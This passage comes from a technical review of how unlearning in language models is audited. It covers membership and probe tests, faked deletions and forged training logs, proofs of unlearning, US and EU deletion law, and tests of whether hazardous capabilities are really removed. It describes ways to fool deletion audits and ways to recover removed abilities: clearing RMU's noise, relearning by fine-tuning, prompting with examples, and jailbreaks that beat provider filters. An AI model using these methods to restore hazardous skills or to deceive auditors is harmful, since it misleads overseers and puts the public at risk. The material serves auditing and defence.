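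The retrained Llama models passed all four checks on ArxivMIA in all three runs. No tested version of three approximate methods did. For one of these methods, a form of gradient difference, the average AUC on the membership test was within the accepted range at four of seven strengths, but the models' perplexity on retained text had risen at least 12-fold. These models no longer worked, yet they would have passed an audit that used only the membership test.

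Averages can also be misleading. At another strength, the average over three runs met the limits for shift and perplexity, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership check. Gulati and Wunder therefore require the same model to pass every test.

The thresholds are engineering choices, and the experiments cover only small models with low-rank adapters. The retrained reference starts from the same pretrained model and tokenizer. That is correct here because the forget set appeared only in the fine-tuning data, but it would be wrong for auditing a deletion from pretraining data.

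Gulati and Wunder also tested whether an auditor with two checkpoints can tell which records a company deleted. Their two best tests had AUCs of at least 0.993. But if only one record in 101 had been deleted, an estimated 37% to 79% of the tests' flags would be correct. For example, suppose a company deletes 100 records and keeps 10,000. A test that finds 95% of the deleted records and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces 95 correct flags and 100 false ones.

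### Information left in internal vectors

After unlearning, a model's outputs can look right while its internal vectors still distinguish the forget set (the data it was meant to forget) from other text. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) tested for this in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* using linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's vector for a text whether the text belongs to the forget set. The probes still worked after every major unlearning method they tried.

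Their audit then compares the old model's vectors, B, with the new model's, U. If Y records whether a text is in the forget set, the information about Y in the old vectors has two parts:

information in B = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge.

Unlearned knowledge is present only in the original model (B), while residual knowledge is present in both B and the unlearned model (U). Training one probe on each model, with a penalty when their predictions differ, gives an estimate of the residual knowledge. The better the probes predict whether a text is in the forget set (Y) while agreeing with each other, the more information about Y the two models share. This shared information can be at most 1 bit when half the texts are in the forget set.

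These results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies. Forget quality measures how closely a model's outputs match those of a retrained model. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
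| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | Not reported | 0.002 | |

The retrained model scored 0.002, so the audit would pass a reference gate. The success of attacks that restore forgotten material also correlated more strongly with residual knowledge than with a membership test. For fine-tuning attacks on Llama, the correlations were 0.60 for residual knowledge and 0.41 for the membership test.

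Each sum should equal the information in the old model's vectors, which doesn't depend on the unlearning method. But the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, so the exact values of the estimates are unreliable, even if the ranking is right.

RMU's low score also needs caution, because the scrambled vectors it produces would defeat a linear probe whether or not the knowledge is gone.

Goel and colleagues suggest using their probes in a live system that refuses a question when the probes on both models agree that it concerns the forget set. This raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 after RMU. However, the system runs the old model on every question, so the company would have to keep the model that the deletion was meant to replace.

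### Applying the audit to routers and reward models

Goel and colleagues propose extending their audit to output probabilities, individual layers and attention heads. The same calculation would work on a router's scores, with B and U as the scores before and after unlearning.

The result of probing a router's scores for removed data would be hard to interpret. The scores are a linear function of the vector the router receives, so a linear probe on that vector can detect anything that a linear probe on the scores can. Finding no leak in the scores therefore wouldn't show that the vector is free of leaks. A leak in the scores wouldn't prove that the router holds a trace either, since Tan and colleagues found a leak even with a frozen router.

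An auditor could isolate the effect of the router's parameters by giving the router vectors from a model that never trained on the forget set. If the forget set were chosen at random, those vectors would contain no information about which texts were in it, so any such information in the router's scores would have to come from the router. This works in an experiment, but people don't choose at random what to have deleted.

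A reward model's output is less suitable for a linear probe, because it is a single number for each response. The auditor could use the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, but a linear probe on one number can only apply a threshold. If careless unlearning pushed half the deleted pairs to very large differences and half to very small ones, no threshold would separate them well from ordinary pairs. A probe on the reward model's hidden layers could detect more, but the auditor would still need models trained without the same people's data for comparison.

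### Small forget sets

Most deletion requests concern very little data, which makes it hard to test whether the deletion worked. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that a model's accuracy on a few deleted samples may barely change even after a successful deletion. Some auditors instead plant recognizable samples before training, but the paper also notes that the signal from these samples can fade when the developer later fine-tunes or prunes the model.

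Testing many records together gives a stronger signal. Huang, Li and Li (2021), in *EMA*, guess whether each record was in the training data, then test whether the guesses are consistent with all of the records having been in it. This gave the right answer for every set they tried, each containing either 2,000 digit images or 800 chest X-rays.

Their second step is fragile, however. It treats the whole set as removed if the membership results differ significantly from a list in which every record is a member. With 2,000 images and a standard two-sided t-test, three missed members are enough, so the audit could declare the set removed even after identifying the other 1,997 images as training data.

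*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* tests a claimed value of ε instead. In its simplest form, the auditor takes two batches of data, picks one at random to include in training, and then runs the unlearning method on it. Another program sees only the final model and guesses which batch it was. If the method meets the usual guarantee with δ = 0, the chance of a correct guess is at most

e^(2ε) ÷ (1 + e^(2ε)).

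The exponent is 2ε because the two possible models can each differ from the retrained one by ε. If the guesses are right 88% of the time over many runs, ε must be at least about 1. The actual audit uses more batches and lets the program skip those it is unsure about.

For methods with a mathematical guarantee, the paper found only very small lower bounds on ε, so the audit didn't contradict the guarantees. For methods without one, the bounds often exceeded 50, which is too large for any guarantee to be meaningful. But the auditor has to repeat training and unlearning many times, and needs large batches to detect anything from the guaranteed methods. The result describes the method in general, so an auditor can't use it to confirm that a company deleted one person's record.

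### When nobody can afford the reference

Auditors can rarely afford to retrain a large language model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that this makes definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model generally not auditable, and proposes a test of statistical independence that doesn't need one.

Gulati and Wunder propose retraining for a few representative deletions, using the results to validate the tests, and then applying the tests to other deletions. Even this is realistic only for fine-tuning or smaller models. The problem is less serious for auxiliary components that are quick to rebuild, such as tokenizers.

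### Faking a deletion

All these audits assume that the company cooperates. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, considers a company that alters its logs or fine-tunes its model to pass the audit.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, show that it is easy to fake a deletion in an image classifier. They fake the removal of a whole class by retraining only the last layer to give uncertain answers for it. To fake the removal of individual images, they leave the model unchanged and add a filter that recognizes those exact images. The filter replaces the model's answer with one the model gave for an image it had never trained on. These tricks deceived audits of the model's outputs about 97% of the time.

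Their own audit compares the two models' internal vectors for each image. It checks which units are most active, which direction the vector points in, which images are its nearest neighbours, and how well it fits its class. At least two of these four measures must change more for the deleted images than for similar retained ones. The audit rejected more than 99% of the faked deletions and correctly classified 94.9% of cases when the request concerned individual images.

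But a change in the vectors doesn't prove that the data's influence is gone, and a company could pass the audit by scrambling them. A correct deletion could also fail it, because a model retrained without a photograph may treat that photograph almost exactly as before if the retain set contains many near-duplicates.

A company can also fake the record of how it trained a model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues call this forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). Each training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch. Suppose Alice's record has a gradient of 4 for some weight and shared a batch with a record whose gradient is 2. The average is 3. Two other records with gradients of 1 and 5 have the same average, so the company can log those instead and claim it never used Alice's record. The final weights don't need to change to match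 the new log. In a real model, the averages have to match for every weight, but Thudi and colleagues found close enough matches on standard datasets.

They conclude that nobody can prove unlearning from the final weights, and that an auditor can only verify which procedure the company ran. This is a serious objection to any test that compares the parameters of two models, but it leaves the usual definition of unlearning intact, because that compares the distributions of models that two procedures produce. The forged log also depends on Alice's record, because the company chose the replacement batch to match her gradient.

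### Proof of unlearning

A company can answer these objections by proving that it ran the right procedure. Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, do this with a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can sign statements about the programs it runs. Their system builds on SISA and works as follows:

1. Alice uploads her data with a digest, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data.
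2. The enclave trains the models and publishes a digest of the result.
3. Alice sends a test question and receives a prediction with a signed proof that it came from those models.
4. When she requests deletion, the enclave removes her record from its list of permitted data, retrains the affected models and publishes a new digest.
5. She asks another question and checks that the new models answered it.

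The last step matters because a company could unlearn a spare copy of the model and keep using the original. A second enclave can go on checking later predictions so that Alice doesn't have to.

Cryptography can replace the special hardware. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it performed a calculation without revealing the data. According to the paper, a dishonest company can prove each training step and still forge a deletion by choosing convenient batches, so it also has to commit to a rule for selecting batches before it trains.

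These proofs cover only the computation included in them. Weng and colleagues explicitly leave out extra copies of data or models, deletion from physical storage, and removal requests that depend on earlier predictions. A valid proof for the retrained models would not cover an old checkpoint, a search index or a reward model elsewhere in the company. To prove that the whole system is free of the removed data, the company would first need an inventory of its components, then a proof for each one.

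### What US regulators can order deleted

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has avoided the problem of verifying unlearning by ordering companies to destroy whole models. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that developed face recognition, sets three deadlines:

- 30 days to delete photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
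- 90 days to delete the face embeddings of users who hadn't expressly consented to them.
- 90 days to delete all "Affected Work Product".

The order defines Affected Work Product as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users. It makes no exception for a model that has unlearned the data. The definition would cover a router or a set of normalization statistics as part of an affected model, and would also cover a separate reward model trained on the photos. The order covers stored vectors separately, defining a face embedding as data derived "in whole or in part" from an image of someone's face.

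Other components are harder to classify. A saved sum of gradients is neither a model nor obviously an algorithm. The earlier 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, quoted in Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, was broader and covered "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that originated from the data. That would include the gradients, as well as caches, logs and summaries. The FTC's 2022 settlement with Weight Watchers, which Gesser, Rubin and Gressel describe, returned to "models or algorithms", in this case those developed with children's data.

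The Everalbum order requires the company to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, but it doesn't require a technical test. An inventory would therefore be the main evidence for the statement. The FTC may use such orders less in future. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that Commissioner Mark Meador called them "the more extreme measures" but said all options remained open.

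### How European regulators treat trained models

Under European law, the first question is whether a model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, says in Opinion 28/2024 that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it (EDPB, 2024). A model isn't anonymous if someone could obtain information about identifiable people in its training data by "means reasonably likely to be used". Regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

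The opinion describes a deep-learning model by its layers, their weights, the functions between them and possibly other operations. That description would include a router and normalization layers. The opinion distinguishes the model from the AI system built around it, and search indexes and caches are part of that system. The General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, so applying it to indexes and caches doesn't require a special theory of what a model absorbs.

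This legal test differs from comparing a system with a retrained reference. An outdated average of four people's ages may well be personal data, because it can reveal the deleted age. A rounded average of a million ages probably isn't, although it could still differ from the average the company would have calculated without the deleted record. A company could therefore comply with the law and still fail the strictest technical definitions of removal.

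If a company unlawfully trained a model on personal data, regulators can impose fines, temporarily limit processing, or order the deletion of part or all of the dataset or of the model itself, according to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024). They have to consider whether the measure is proportionate, including whether the company could retrain the model instead. People can also request erasure, which *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* notes may be technically complex for a trained model.

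## Auditing the removal of a capability

Unlike a data audit, a capability audit has no list of records to start from. A developer can delete every document it has found on a subject and still have a system that is good at that subject. The model may learn the same skill from other text, and a search index or tool can supply what the model lacks.

For example, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) recounts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French. Its training text consisted of English documents, a few of which contained short French phrases. Deleting every French document would have left those phrases in place.

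Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that much of the knowledge behind biological weapons is ordinary biology, so a model might learn enough of it from general sources. A filter broad enough to prevent that could make the model useless for biology.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI published a rare comparison of the same model trained with and without hazardous data. It had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot didn't want the release to extend the limits of what freely available models can do.

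Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows the main pass over a large body of text. According to Maier's summary of the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking skills grew with post-training and traced them to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

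Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without it (the released version) | 81.0% |

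The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security data and 47.7 points without it, so removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

The released model never saw the removed data in the training stages that Moonshot filtered, so it is a retrained reference for those stages. Perfectly deleting the same data from the other version should therefore also leave a model that solves about 81% of the tasks. That model would pass an audit of data removal even though it had not lost the ability to hack.

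The scores don't show where the remaining ability came from. General coding practice may teach most of what an exploit requires, or the filter may have missed some security material. Both versions also kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

The 9.5-point difference may also matter less to an attacker, who can make more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, solving 81% within three attempts would mean a success rate of 43% per attempt. Five attempts would then solve 94%, more than the unfiltered model solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but an auditor should still test with different numbers of attempts.

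### Benchmark accuracy

On a test like WMDP with 400 questions, a model that only guesses would score between 21% and 29% about 95% of the time. A score of 15% would suggest that the model either can recognize right answers and avoids them or keeps choosing a letter that is rarely correct, so it would not mean better removal.

On open-ended tasks, guessing scores close to zero, and the result depends on what counts as success. NIST, the US standards agency, gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, which tracks milestones in the development of an exploit. But K3 never managed to run code of its choice on 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. The strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. An auditor who looked only at the final outcome would have missed K3's partial skills,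 which an expert might be able to build on.

Rathi and Radford's experiments show how a model performs when it has learned very little about a subject. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text with the medical content filtered out. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject because models of this size are too weak to show dangerous capabilities. On two medical exams, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing would, and they showed no noticeable loss on other subjects.

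Filtering individual tokens worked much better than discarding whole documents. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

Prediction loss can overstate how much a model has forgotten. Suppose deleting part of a model cuts the probability of the correct Spanish word from 0.1 to 0.000001. The loss on that word rises by 11.5, but the model may only have learned to avoid Spanish words in general. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed Spanish from a small bilingual model, then trained a correction to the model's token scores before measuring the loss, so that a general avoidance of Spanish words would not count as forgetting.

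### Changed prompts

A model can fail a benchmark's questions and still answer them when they are asked in another form. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) tests seven families of prompts that might recover a removed fact. One family inverts the relation. For example, after a model has unlearned who wrote a book, the tester might ask what that author wrote.

The paper compares unlearning only the listed facts with unlearning both those facts and related facts that support them. The broader method leaked less with every family of prompts in all three kinds of deletion tested. The difference averaged 36.8 percentage points and was largest, at 55 points, for inverted questions. Unlearning only the listed facts therefore left many of them recoverable.

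### Clearing the noise from RMU

An auditor should also look inside the model, as the example of RMU shows. This method pushes a model's internal vectors for hazardous text towards a random direction. After RMU, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr answered hazardous questions with gibberish.

In 2024, researchers tested how much of this effect was only noise. They ran hazardous prompts through the original and unlearned models and used the average difference between the two models' vectors to estimate the noise direction, û. Then they removed that direction from each vector x in the unlearned model:

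x′ = x − (x · û)û.

Suppose the original vector is (2, 1), û is (0.6, 0.8), and RMU adds ten times û. The new vector x is (8, 9), and x · û is 12. Subtracting 12û from x leaves (0.8, −0.6). Removing the original vector's component along û gives the same result, so the subtraction eliminates the noise regardless of its size. The only loss is the original vector's component along û, which is one direction among thousands in a real model.

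With the noise cleared, Zephyr wrote coherent answers again, though some were wrong. It recovered about 71% of the accuracy that RMU had removed on the biology part of WMDP and about 45% of the accuracy lost on the cybersecurity part.

The remaining 29% and 55% could be knowledge that was erased or knowledge that this operation couldn't recover. The researchers suspected that RMU had repurposed neurons that used to process hazardous text, but their preliminary checks were inconclusive. Further training can recover more, as it did in Jin and colleagues' tests on a different model.

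The noise test is more useful to auditors than to attackers, because it uses the original model to find û, and someone who has the original model doesn't need to repair the unlearned one. However, hazardous prompts produce unusually large vectors after RMU, so an attacker might be able to estimate û without the original.

### Probing for answers

Goel and colleagues trained internal probes to recognize text from the forget set. A capability audit needs a different target, because a model can recognize a subject without being good at it. Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. The filtered models could evidently tell which questions were medical, although they could hardly answer them. A probe for medical text would probably succeed on these models too, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that they had kept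 the capability.

The auditor should train a probe to predict the correct answer from the unlearned model's internal vectors, then test it on new questions. The auditor should also train a second probe in the same way on a model that never had the data, because a probe may learn some of the subject from its own training questions. If the probe picks the right answer 60% of the time for the unlearned model and 35% for the other, the 25-point difference suggests that the unlearned model still contains knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers.

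### Relearning speed

Fine-tuning on the removed subject can reveal knowledge that prompts and probes miss. But any model improves when trained on a subject, so recovery alone doesn't show that the knowledge was still there. The auditor has to compare the unlearned model's rate of improvement with that of a model that never had the data.

Cloud and colleagues made this comparison with a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that contained a word such as "forest" or "tree", about a fifth of the data. They compared four methods:

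- Data filtering trains a new model without the forget stories.
- RMU scrambles the finished model's vectors for those stories.
- Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA) adds spare neurons, uses gradient routing to concentrate learning from the forget stories there, and then deletes them.
- DEMix plus ablation trains separate experts on the forget and retain stories, then deletes the forget expert.

They then fine-tuned each model on 64 forget stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other forget stories during training. Using the lowest loss assumes the attacker stops training at the best moment, and using other stories ensures that the model can't succeed by memorizing the 64.

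When the researchers had labelled every forget story, RMU produced the highest loss before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning undid most of its effect. Data filtering was the most resistant to fine-tuning. ERA did about as well as RMU after a correction for the general damage it caused, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

The methods ranked differently when some forget stories had no label and were treated as retained data. ERA then beat data filtering, though its performance on the retained stories suffered somewhat. Deleting the DEMix expert even improved predictions of forget stories, because the retain expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forget stories. Removing an expert named after a subject therefore doesn't ensure that the rest of the model performs poorly on that subject.

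Cloud and colleagues also applied gradient routing to virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the virology neurons immediately raised loss by 1.687 on hazardous biology text and by 1.939 on general text, so the deletion harmed performance on general text too. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, then retrained it on two hazardous examples. Loss was still 0.182 above its original level on the hazardous text and 0.032 above it on general text, which means perplexity was about 20% and 3% higher. Both figures compare the model with its original state, so they don't show how quickly a model with no virology training would have learned.

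Shilov and colleagues' 2025 experiment does include that reference. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves some neurons and attention heads for biology, prevents labelled biology text from updating anything else, and sets the reserved parts to zero after training. They then fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

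| Method | Biology tokens needed | Compared with strict filtering |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 14% |
| Weak filtering (biology articles removed) | 85 million | 92% |
| Strict filtering (medicine, chemistry and environment also removed) | 92 million | 100% |
| SGTM | 92 million | 100% |

The RMU model relearned biology with about a seventh of the text that the filtered models needed, which is strong evidence that it had retained much of its biology knowledge. The small gap between the two filtered models may reflect what the weakly filtered one learned from neighbouring subjects. An auditor's reference model should therefore be trained on the same data from neighbouring subjects as the model under test.

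Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern in 2026. Their filtered models were ten times as robust to this kind of fine-tuning as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause of unlearning failures, so an auditor should also try fine-tuning on harmless text whose sentence structure resembles that of the forget set, even if the text is about a different subject.

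Slow relearning shows that knowledge is absent, but it doesn't make a model safe to release. Someone could still restore the ability in Shilov and colleagues' best models by training them on 92 million tokens of biology text.

### Testing the whole system

A capability audit can use the same component inventory as a data audit, but the auditor checks what each component would let someone do. A search index therefore belongs in the audit even if none of its documents were in the training data.

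The auditor should run the tests with retrieval on and off, and do the same with a filtered reference model. Here is an invented example on a four-choice test:

| Model | Retrieval off | Retrieval on |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 26% | 70% |
| Filtered reference | 26% | 45% |

Without retrieval, both models appear to lack the removed knowledge. Retrieval raises the reference model's score by 19 points, all from the documents, and the unlearned model's by 44. The extra 25 points suggest that the unlearned model's weights still contain knowledge that helps it use the documents. Even if both models had reached 45%, the documents would still give the system part of the capability, so the developer would have to restrict the index.

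The best removal method may depend on which test the auditor runs. Fine-tuning easily undoes RMU, but RMU should scramble the model's representations of hazardous text retrieved by a search, which could stop the model from using that text. Data filtering resists fine-tuning but doesn't stop a model from using information about the subject in its prompt.

The auditor also has to detach any added adapters or gates, because the original model may be intact underneath. In a mixture of experts, the auditor should force the original expert choices and reinstall any experts that the developer removed from the model but saved, as with REX.

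Older checkpoints matter to an audit if they are more capable than the audited model. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, but K3 solved only a third of the exploit tasks, so it doesn't make the removed capability easier for attackers to get. A copy of the K3.1 Pro version that solved 90.5% would, because that version has all the capability that the data removal took away. Moonshot trained it to measure the removal's effect.

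### Hosted models and released weights

Which of these tests matter most depends on what people can do with the model. Users of a hosted model can reach it only through the provider's website or API, but once a developer releases the weights, anyone can change them and build a different system around them.

| Configuration | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete product, with safety filters on | Main test | Weak test, because users can remove the filters |
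| Developer's search index and tools | Essential if the product uses them | Relevant if the developer publishes them, or others can copy them |
| Documents supplied by the user | Essential if users can add text | Essential |
| Fine-tuning | Essential if the provider offers it | Essential |
| Adapters or gates detached | Relevant to theft and insiders | Essential if the release includes the original weights |
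| Original expert choices restored | Relevant to theft and insiders | Essential for a mixture of experts |
| Removed experts put back | Essential if some customers can use them; otherwise relevant to theft | Relevant if the experts are public or someone steals them |
| Older checkpoints | Essential if the provider still offers them; otherwise relevant to theft | Essential if they are public |

A provider might object that testing a hosted model with full access to its weights makes it look more dangerous than it is. Ordinary users can't clear noise from its vectors or choose its experts, and the provider can block suspicious requests. The tests of Kimi K3 had a related problem. TechInformed notes that the evaluators switched off system-level safeguards that are on in the public versions of the closed American models. The scores measure what those models can do, but most users would find it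 harder to get the same help from them.

Restrictions on access don't always prevent recovery, though the objection holds for the immediate risk from ordinary users. Zhu and colleagues added worked examples to prompts, which requires no access to the weights, and recovered about as much from an RMU model as forcing the original expert choices did. Rathi and Radford also point out that jailbreaks requiring few resources have defeated the classifiers that providers use to screen requests and answers.

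A provider should therefore report results from two kinds of tests. Tests of the complete product support a claim that users can't easily obtain the capability. To claim that the capability has been removed, the developer also needs tests with full access, because that claim has to stay true if someone steals the weights or the provider adds a fine-tuning service.

The full-access tests of an open-weight model have to come before release because, as Constantin notes, nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it. A provider that finds a weakness in a hosted model can change the system the same day.
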